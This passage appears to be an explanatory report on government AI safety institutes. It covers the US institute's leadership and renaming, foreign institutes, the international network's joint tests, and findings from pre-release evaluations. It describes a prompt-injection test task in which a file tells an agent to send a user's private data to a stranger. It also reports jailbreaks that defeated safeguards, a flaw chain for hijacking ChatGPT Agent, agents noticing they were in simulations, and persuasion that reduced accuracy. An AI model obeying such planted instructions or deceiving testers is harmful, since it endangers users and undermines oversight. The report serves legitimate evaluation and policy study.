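AI companies wanted the institute to continue. It tested their models but could not punish them, and dealing with one competent office in Washington was more convenient than answering separate requests from the defence, energy and homeland security departments. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the institute, attributed its survival to support from lawmakers, industry and the public. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*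 quotes him and adds that the government's work in this field began at NIST during Trump's first term. Republicans could use that history to present the institute as something other than Biden's invention. Carson's group had an interest in describing its cause as popular, but the companies' letter of October 2024 supports his account.

The institute could also serve the new administration's aims. Officials who wanted to beat China needed people who could measure how good Chinese models were, and testing those models for backdoors could discourage American businesses from using them. The team Kelly had hired to find dangers in American models had most of the skills for this work.

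The mandatory reporting duty disappeared while the voluntary institute stayed, which supports the view that industry's wishes counted. This is not conclusive, because the duty depended on the order in a way that the institute did not. The lack of a statute left the institute unprotected, but it also let Lutnick adapt the institute to his own purposes without having to choose between keeping a Biden law and fighting in Congress to repeal it.

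### Two directors in three months

The institute's troubles in 2026 started in April, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director and then dropped him. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. AP reported that the department hired him and fired him within days.

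A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Burns may therefore have lost the job because he had worked for Anthropic, though nobody has confirmed it. If so, the institute has a lasting hiring problem, since most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of a few companies.

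His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that no one had given a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, was also new to his main job, as NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation on 6 July. He had to fit leading the institute around learning to run an agency of several thousand people.

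The institute also lost much of the help of Christiano, its best-known scientist. In August he returned to his former research group as executive director, while remaining a senior technical adviser to NIST. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which announced that he would stay out of NIST's model evaluations and its work on OpenAI. NIST had recruited him in 2024 for those evaluations.

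### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the institute as concerns about national security grew. A week earlier Trump had signed an executive order that assigned the testing of models' hacking abilities to a classified process run by other agencies. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the institute had been told to stop publishing its test results.

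In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Budd agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential and that some information needed protection, but he wanted the institute to keep publishing as much as possible. He argued that outside researchers build on its findings and that businesses had learned from its reports that DeepSeek's models had serious security weaknesses. He was defending the institute on the administration's own terms, as a help to American companies competing with China. In August, more members of Congress asked about the halt, and by then OpenAI had called for more money and support for the institute.

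Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed report on what an unreleased model can do to a power company's computers could help attackers. The case for keeping general conclusions secret, such as whether a company's safeguards held, is weaker, and Britain's institute has continued to publish those.

The halt was never complete. The institute's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the first report of the halt. In early December NIST was asking for comments by 22 February 2027 on a new draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. It had also published the institute's advice on preparing for incidents while companies train and test their models. Staff were therefore still allowed to explain how to test a model and to report on at least one Chinese system. The public mainly lost findings about American frontier models, which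 the institute is best placed to examine.

### The third name

The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" in an executive order on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026; Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Reuters was using the new name by 12 October. The renaming most likely happened soon after the order, since NIST changed its main AI page the next day.

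This renaming, unlike the one in 2025, was unrelated to the institute's work. It causes some confusion because the institute tests existing systems, not superintelligence as the researchers use the term.

### Its strength in 2024 and in late 2026

| Measure | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the head of government | Low to medium. NIST and the Commerce Department stood in between, though Kelly came from the White House. | Medium. Staff report informally to a White House office, but the institute has no permanent director to speak for it. |
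| Legal power | None. | None. |
| Money and staff | Low. It had about a dozen staff and $10 million. | Low. It still has $10 million a year, and experienced people have left. |
| Access to models | Medium. Two leading companies agreed in August to share models before release. | Medium to high. It has a part in the administration's testing before release, and American agencies have seen some models before the British did. All of this is voluntary. |

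The budget is the most informative entry, since it did not grow even when the president took up the subject, and inflation has slightly reduced its value. The rating for access is less certain because the White House can share a model with other agencies without including the institute.

### Closer to the White House

According to Reuters' summary of The Information's reporting, Lutnick had already invited two White House officials in about April to manage the institute jointly with his department. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to whom Budd addressed his letter. In October the administration planned to have the three senior officials who were moving to the White House report to Kratsios and Cairncross. AP's story of 8 November, which relies on two anonymous former officials, describes a looser arrangement in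 which the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute was still officially part of NIST.

Critics see a threat to its independence. They worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, and that decisions about hacking or biological weapons could become political. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts make such policy. Companies show NIST their unreleased products partly because it has no stake in the results. The White House has a stake because Trump has based his policy on the companies' "self-policing" and his administration has quarrelled openly with Anthropic. A bad test result for a favoured company would embarrass the president, while the administration might welcome a bad result for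 Anthropic.

Others told AP that the move could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Distance from power had not served it well. It spent two and a half years two levels below the cabinet, independent but short of money, and neither secretary who oversaw it made it a priority for long. Britain's institute, by contrast, gained from moving to the centre of government. An informal link is also quicker than sending a finding about a dangerous model through NIST and Commerce, which matters most when a company plans to release the model within days.

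The two readings can both be right, because a president can listen to an institute and also keep its findings from everyone else. So far, the American and British cases differ in what has been published. Burnham's office released the British directors' letter at once, even though it was alarming. The American institute's results on frontier models stopped appearing about two months after the White House officials were invited to help run it. The closer link had also brought no new money by November. On this evidence the critics have the better argument, although the closer reporting line is only a few months old. A larger budget, or a published report that was unwelcome to a company on good terms with the president, would be a strong reason to reconsider.

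## What did other countries build, and what did the international network add?

Most governments that followed Britain and the United States gave the job of testing AI models to an existing agency, research centre or regulator. This was quick and cheap, but it left several of the new institutes with few people who could test a model. The international network that connects the institutes has improved their testing methods, but there is little public sign that members use it to share secret findings or unreleased models.

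### Six designs from 2024

The table shows six of these bodies as they stood in 2024, when some were still being set up. "Unclear" marks figures that governments had not clearly published. Most of the funding figures come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by CFG, a European think tank.

| Body | Host | Mandate | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Studying evaluation methods and writing guides; no research and development of its own | Unclear at first; then ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) from a supplementary budget | Unclear |
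| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Testing, safe design and ways to trace AI-generated content | S$50 million (US$37 million) set-up grant from 2022 | Unclear |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal industry ministry | Research on the risks of advanced AI | C$50 million over five years | Unclear |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Testing and research | Unclear overall; $1.8 million a year for research on AI-generated content | At least 30 planned |
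| France's AI evaluation centre | Inria (computer science) and LNE (measurement and product testing) | Developing tests and running regular evaluation campaigns | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | European Commission's digital department | Applying the AI Act, drafting codes of practice, evaluating models and promoting AI | €46.5 million, moved from existing budgets | More than 140 planned |

Japan's institute (J-AISI) was a small secretariat that worked with twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations. It mainly produced guides for companies, including one on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an opponent would. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose many layers of governance made it hard to respond quickly. The institute also had trouble hiring, partly because of limits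 on civil servants' pay.

Singapore gave a new role to an existing research centre that already had researchers and money. CFG credited it with red-teaming a frontier model when the EU AI Office, which also grew out of existing structures, had nothing comparable to show. The online encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* puts the Singaporean institute's funding at S$10 million a year, which is probably the same S$50 million spread over five years.

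Canada's pledge covered five years and came to roughly US$7 million a year, somewhat less than the American institute's $10 million. South Korea put its institute inside a government electronics laboratory and opened it in November 2024. France asked two public bodies to work together, one with long experience of testing products.

The EU AI Office differed most from the others because it was also a regulator. In 2024 the Commission organised it into five units, covering AI safety, regulation and compliance, robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, and AI for the benefit of society. The Commission had designed the office around the AI Act and only later gave it the duties of a safety institute, and CFG doubted that the combination would work. More than 104 days after its launch, the office had no chief scientist and no head of its safety unit, whereas Britain's taskforce had recruited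 well-known research leaders and published a progress report within 81 days.

### India and China

In January 2025 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute on a "hub and spoke" model. A small hub in the government's national AI programme coordinates the work, and universities and other partners carry out the projects. The institute focuses on Indian languages, data and social conditions rather than on testing frontier models before release.

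This approach suits India, which has many languages and no leading frontier developer. India has no member institute in the international network, but the network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu.

China's arrangement is looser still. In February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state research institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the safety institutes. The association represents its members abroad, and members such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory keep their own researchers. Together the members have far more expertise than a secretariat of 30 people, but it is less clear who is responsible for a finding or whether the Chinese government will act on it.

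China is not in the network either, and its government has promoted a separate forum. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in the city, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening Japan's institute (内閣府, 2026). China also published a 13-point plan for global AI governance and promised support for poorer countries.

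### Who grew, and who changed purpose

Japan has changed course the most. In the same plan, dated April 2026, its Cabinet Office listed the institute's shortcomings in its first two years. The institute had 31 staff, some of whom also worked for its host or a research institute. It could not build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, so it relied on partners' work and on contractors such as the electronics company NEC. It had not examined models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of people and money and concluded that the institute had produced only guides for companies.

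In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200 staff at Japan's AI safety institute, about as many as at Britain's. A supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times the earlier ¥380 million and nearly six times the American institute's annual budget. The institute is to develop its own tests, assess whether frontier models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and support the government when AI causes a serious incident. It signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 to share evaluation methods and develop tools, and the Cabinet Office wants it to test new products from companies with such agreements.

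The Cabinet Office plans for the institute to have 60 staff within a year and 100 within about three, a less ambitious timetable than Takaichi's target. Supplementary budgets are one-off, and officials were still considering how to give the institute stable funding. A July presentation by J-AISI (2026) shows that the institute had replaced its six teams with three, for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. Its host had become the Innovation Platform Agency, which keeps the initials IPA. Japan now wants its institute to do research, but building one like Britain's will take years.

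Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that its sharply higher funding for 2026 would go towards more testing capacity and partnerships with firms such as Scale AI. He thought safety institutes in general were moving from theoretical threats to security risks such as malicious use.

The EU AI Office gained technical experience, although its size is uncertain. J-AISI put the office's staff at about 60 in March 2026, far below the Commission's plan for more than 140. The two figures may not count the same people, since many of the office's employees work on regulation or innovation. By July 2025 the office could run tests itself. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists it as one of only three network members that ran hacking evaluations of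 AI agents.

There is less evidence of growth in Singapore, Canada and France. Singapore's institute has had more influence than its size suggests because it has run much of the network's testing. Canada's institute joined Britain's in launching the Alignment Project in July 2025, a fund of about ¥3 billion (£15 million) for research on keeping AI under control. France reorganised its effort in early 2025 as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which coordinates several existing public bodies, including Inria and LNE.

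Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own institute, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The institute's scope was still unsettled in August. Germany had signed the network's founding statement two years earlier but was not among the first members.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

Before the network existed, the institutes worked in pairs. The United States signed an agreement with Britain in April 2024 and began a dialogue with the EU AI Office, while Britain made arrangements with Canada and France. Two-way agreements can allow close cooperation, but ten bodies would need 45 of them to connect every pair.

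At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent on cooperation in the science of AI safety, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the statement set no specific goals or methods and mentioned only activities that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research and exchanging tests. CSIS worried that another international forum would take up the time of the few officials who understood the subject.

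Germany and Italy had also signed in Seoul, but they were not among the network's ten initial members. The US government announced the last of these, Kenya, in September. The other nine were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Most were rich, and all were on reasonably good terms with Washington. This made agreement easier, but the network left out China, the main rival of the American AI companies.

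The American institute chaired the members' first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), they had four priorities: research, best practice in testing, common ways to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, reproducible, regularly updated and open to many kinds of participants. These principles are sensible, but they do not define how much risk is acceptable. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations, and nothing they signed bound a government to act on a test result.

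Governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research. All of it was connected with AI-generated content, such as fake sexual images, impersonation and fraud, and none of it specifically with weapons or loss of control. The pledges were as follows:

| Source | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million, partly for building capacity in poorer countries |
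| John S. and James L. Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The $11 million total counts only one year of the Korean and Australian funding. More than a third of it came from private sources. USAID's pledge was the largest for a single year but also the least secure, because the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. According to the Australian Government, Australia and Canada led a research agenda on AI-generated content, which the network published in July 2025.

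### How a joint test works

The network's most practical work has been joint testing, in which several institutes test the same models and compare results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the first exercise, a pilot, in October and November 2024, meeting every week. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the aim was to learn how to test together rather than to discover anything new about the model.

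All three teams gave Llama the same set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples. The Americans measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. With a pass mark of 92%, the model would have passed in the American and British tests but failed in the Singaporean one.

The teams shared their code and read the model's answers to find the cause. Their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways, and they set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

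On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the scores differed because the testers deliberately chose different methods. The Americans refined their instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. With basic instructions and no step-by-step reasoning, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. None of these scores is simply wrong. The extra effort makes sense for measuring the model's best performance, but perhaps not for measuring what ordinary users will see.

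The second exercise, in early 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages. The report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers languages from French and Japanese to Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The third, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which can use software tools as well as answer questions. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. In Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Singapore's part went through these steps:

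1. The participants collected tasks from public English-language tests and adapted them for agents. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation.
2. They translated the tasks and the simulated tools into eight languages, with native speakers checking the results. Each language had 156 tasks and 132 tools.
3. Singapore's institute ran two models on the tasks with its testing software, Moonshot.
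4. Two other language models judged whether the agents had behaved safely.
5. Native speakers at the participating institutes made their own judgements, and Singapore led the comparison.

In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to do something harmless, such as reading a file. The file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. An agent passes if it does what the user asked and ignores the hidden instruction.

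The better model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. In the previous, conversation-only exercise, the best results were close to 99%. Agents therefore seem harder to make safe than chatbots, but the low scores do not mean that most of the agents' actions were dangerous, because in some tasks an agent also failed if it could not operate the tools, which was common. Each test ran only once, and a few agents detected that they were in a simulation.

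The automated judges disagreed with the human ones in 15% to 41% of cases, and were usually more lenient. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Institutes increasingly rely on models to score other models, and a government that did so in Kenya or India could miss many failures. One country would have had difficulty finding these weaknesses alone.

### Who does the testing

The institutes contribute unequally to these exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published reports to establish what each member had done. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the third exercise, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests or variations of their own. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises.

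Kenya's role grew from labelling answers in Kiswahili to designing tasks about frauds that matter in Kenya. But Singapore's institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. If Singapore lost interest in Kenyan fraud, Kenya's institute might not be able to repeat the test. Adan and colleagues argue that shared testing can give a country more to do and still leave it dependent in this way. Canada's similar position suggests that poverty does not fully explain this dependence. The documents do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

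The United States, which had led the trial run and chaired the network, did not take part in the third exercise. By November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later joint test.

### A new name and a guide

The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American institute had done six months earlier. The new name also described the network's work fairly well, since its joint exercises had been about measurement from the start.

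The American institute stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego discussions. NIST (2026) said in February that the institute would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science. These two aims need not conflict while the members are discussing how to score a test, but they might if the members ever discussed what an American company should do about a bad result.

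Before the Delhi summit that month, the members published UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. One modest result after 15 months was their agreement, reported by J-AISI, that an evaluation needs a clear purpose.

In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), under the network's new initials, NAAIMES. It is meant for independent testers outside government and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep records that help find errors. Much of it addresses problems from the 2024 trial run. The guide took 20 months to produce, and the models changed a great deal in that time. The members plan to write more advice, particularly about agents.

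### What members can share

A network can easily share methods, software, translations and lessons from failed tests, but dangerous details are harder to share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises an essay in which Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold some material, such as test questions about weapons and hacking or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Criminals could use this material, and the questions might end up in developers' training data, where they could help a model score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

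Commercial terms also limit joint testing. A company that gives one institute access to an unreleased model has not agreed to give it to nine others, and it may fear that its secrets will reach a competitor. The trial run avoided this problem by using a public model. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues identified the models only by letters, so readers could learn about testing agents but could not tell which product had failed.

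Unequal skill also gives institutes less reason to share. An institute with secure computers and specialists in biological weapons gains little from showing a sensitive test to one that can neither run nor improve it. Institutes with fewer resources can still contribute, above all languages and knowledge of local crimes, but they have less say over what happens to the results.

Countries therefore do much of their closer cooperation in smaller groups. The American institute has signed agreements with Japan and South Korea. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*.

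On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed their partnership of May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on common security standards and exchange information about frontier models more regularly. They committed only to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the announcement did not mention any money.

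Its most important provision may be the plan for Britain and Canada to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance has long-established rules for handling secrets, while the institutes' network would have to write its own. But the European Union and five of the network's countries (France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) are not in the alliance. Even membership does not guarantee access to models, since the White House kept new American ones from Britain's testers for 17 days that autumn.

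## What did the institutes' tests find, and did the findings change anything?

In 2024 the British and American institutes found that leading AI models could answer chemistry and biology questions about as well as scientists with doctorates. The models could manage only fairly simple hacking tasks, and testers easily got round their safeguards. Models have since become much better at hacking, and their safeguards are harder to defeat. The clearest effect of the tests is that companies strengthened many of those safeguards after government testers reported weaknesses. The tests' effect on release dates and ministers' decisions is harder to trace.

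### One evaluation from start to finish

The British institute's hacking test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024 is a good example of how an evaluation works.

Testers begin by choosing a risk. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) focused on the most serious harms and on subjects where a government knows things that others do not, according to its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its staff then worked out a risk model, which lists the steps from an AI system's ability to real-world harm. For hacking, they listed nine skills, such as finding a weakness in software, exploiting it and moving through a network, and tested Sonnet on six of them.

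Because attacking real targets would be dangerous, the staff tested the model on "capture the flag" challenges, in which it has to find a string of text hidden in a practice computer system. Of the 47 challenges, 15 came from a public competition, and specialists wrote the other 32 privately to reduce the chance that the model had seen the answers in training. Experts rated each challenge by the kind of person who could solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten.

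To draw out the model's full ability, the testers then turn it into an agent, because a model that only produces text cannot break into anything. Their software sends the model the task and a list of tools, runs the command the model proposes on an isolated virtual computer, returns the output, and repeats this until the model finds the flag or runs out of steps. The staff first tried this on separate practice tasks and fixed problems that limited the model's performance. In the main test, Sonnet had ten attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once, which is reasonable for hacking because a real attacker can also keep trying. On a few challenges it failed, a specialist gave it hints to find out how much human help it needed.

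A test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the new Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert challenges, against 82% for the previous version. At apprentice level it solved 36%, against 29%, but there were only 14 challenges, so the difference was a single challenge (five solved against four). For other subjects, the institutes compare models directly with people or, in the most demanding cases, run human uplift studies.

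AISI's staff write down their methods and draft the report before the model arrives, which saves time and makes it harder to choose a method later because it gives a striking result. The two institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release on 22 October and published them four weeks later. The public learns much less about what ministers receive. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* describes the evaluations as giving governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". Ministers get this evidence without a verdict on whether the model is safe.

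### The Inspect software

The British institute runs its tests with Inspect, its own freely available software. A tester supplies the tasks, the tools the model may use and the rules for scoring. Inspect then manages the exchanges with the model and scores the results against a known answer or with a second language model.

The American institute also uses Inspect. It adapted a public set of 40 hacking challenges to the framework to test OpenAI's o1 model, and was still using Inspect's standard agent in 2026. AISI has also published dozens of ready-made evaluations and added tools for isolating agents and reading the long records of what they did. These tools have become more important as agents have begun taking hundreds of steps in a single test.

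### The first results, in May 2024

The British institute published its first results on 20 May 2024. It had tested five publicly available language models, which it identified only by colour.

The best models solved more than half of 83 hacking challenges written for high-school students but made little progress on 12 written for university students. They did about as well on ten private challenges, so they had probably not just memorised published solutions.

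In chemistry and biology, the models answered more than 600 private questions, and most did about as well as human experts who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. The comparison rested on very few experts, with eleven answering parts of the advanced biology set and only two or three covering each of the other subjects. A language model marked the answers. It passed fewer than 1% of those that human markers had failed, but agreed less with the human markers about which answers were partly correct. Answering questions is also easier than working in a laboratory, and the institute was still preparing tests of planning and practical help.

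The autonomy tests used computer tasks, which the institute sorted by how long they would take a skilled software engineer. The two best models completed 20–40% of the tasks that took less than an hour. No model completed a long task, which could take a person four to 20 hours. The models often planned well at the start but did not check their work or correct early mistakes.

The safeguard results were the most worrying. Most models usually refused openly harmful requests, but when testers used fairly simple attacks, all four models in the published results complied with nearly every request at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so a model that complied with a harmful request might also give correct information.

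### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two joint tests in late 2024 were the first in which both institutes published results for models they had examined before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and findings. The table gives the main scores alongside the best score among the other models in the same exercise.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
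|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Non-expert hacking (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice hacking (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
| Improving other AI models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

In the last row, 0% means the agent did not improve the model it was working on, and 100% means it matched the best improvement people had achieved. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also reported that both institutes could routinely bypass the safeguards they tested.

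The US institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet did much worse than human experts on laboratory procedures, cloning and reading scientific figures, and about as well as they did on tables. It scored slightly higher than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use specialised software, so a test without those tools would have underestimated it.

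The o1 results are harder to interpret. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had received an early version with faults in the way it used tools, and had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. Those faults may partly explain the low software score. The official accounts also differ on the apprentice hacking result. The technical report gives 46%, as in the table, while NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a shorter summary, gives 36%. The one clear advance was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model had solved. On the other tests it was mostly level with models already on the market, which gave little reason to withhold it.

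### From apprentice to expert

A year later, in December 2025, the British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The institute had also tested the first model to complete a task that normally requires more than ten years of experience. On some chemistry and biology tests, models now far outperformed experts with doctorates.

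In 2026 AISI began testing models on complete cyberattacks, which required them to get through a simulated network in many steps. In April it found a significant improvement in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.

The institute also studied how AI changes people's opinions. Its largest experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, involved nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Unlike hacking, this danger can arise in an ordinary conversation without any safeguard failing.

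In September 2025 the American institute compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

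President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered evaluations of this kind, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to read them with some care, but not to dismiss them, since CAISI later published a less convenient finding. In 2025 it had reported that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. But when it evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the Chinese model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

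The same evaluation shows why outside testing is useful. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. The institute found a gap of about eight months, using benchmarks it had fixed in advance, some of which were not public. Britain's comparison of open and closed models found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, the only skill it covered. The two estimates are roughly compatible, since the American one also included mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning. In July the institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking.

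NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. That is a lot of work for a small team, but the count doesn't indicate how thorough the tests were or what the companies did in response.

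### Safeguards repaired

There is good evidence that the tests led companies to repair safeguards before release. In May 2025 the British institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the institute made more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to changes in the product and others to further training of the systems that detect misuse.

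Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters it uses to block dangerous requests, and they tested these on models such as Claude Opus 4 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one attack that exposed a weakness so general that the company redesigned the filters' basic structure instead of blocking only that attack.

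Developers made some repairs after release. In 2025 the American institute found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. A skilled attacker could have combined them with a way of tricking the model itself to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Both companies were describing their own conduct and had an interest in appearing cooperative. But they named specific faults, and the British institute agreed that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its wider figures also show improvement. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's announcement of the trends report, states that defeating safeguards took about 40 times as long as it had before, although the testers still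 found a way round those of every system they examined. The companies' own work probably accounts for part of that improvement. OpenAI, for example, spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards, with the help of several other partners.

### Releases and ministers' decisions

The companies and institutes do not describe any case in which a finding delayed or stopped a release. That does not prove it never happened, because companies seldom announce release dates far ahead and few outsiders would notice a week's delay to fix a fault. Fixing a fault before release can also have the same benefit as a short delay. None of the published tests had a score that would automatically hold a model back. AISI wrote in 2024 that it wanted to define such thresholds in advance, and had only begun to work on them.

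The best-documented ministerial response is Andy Burnham's reply to the institute's letter of November 2026, which rested partly on the institute's own tests. His response included his proposal for an international agreement and the new cabinet committee. The letter clearly shaped what he said, but he might have acted without it because of the recent cyberattack on a British ministry.

The American case is weaker evidence that the findings changed anything. Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to support his government's existing policy, arguing that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Britain's trends report made no policy recommendations. This may protect the institute's reputation for neutrality, but it leaves ministers to decide how to respond to rising scores.

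### Too little time

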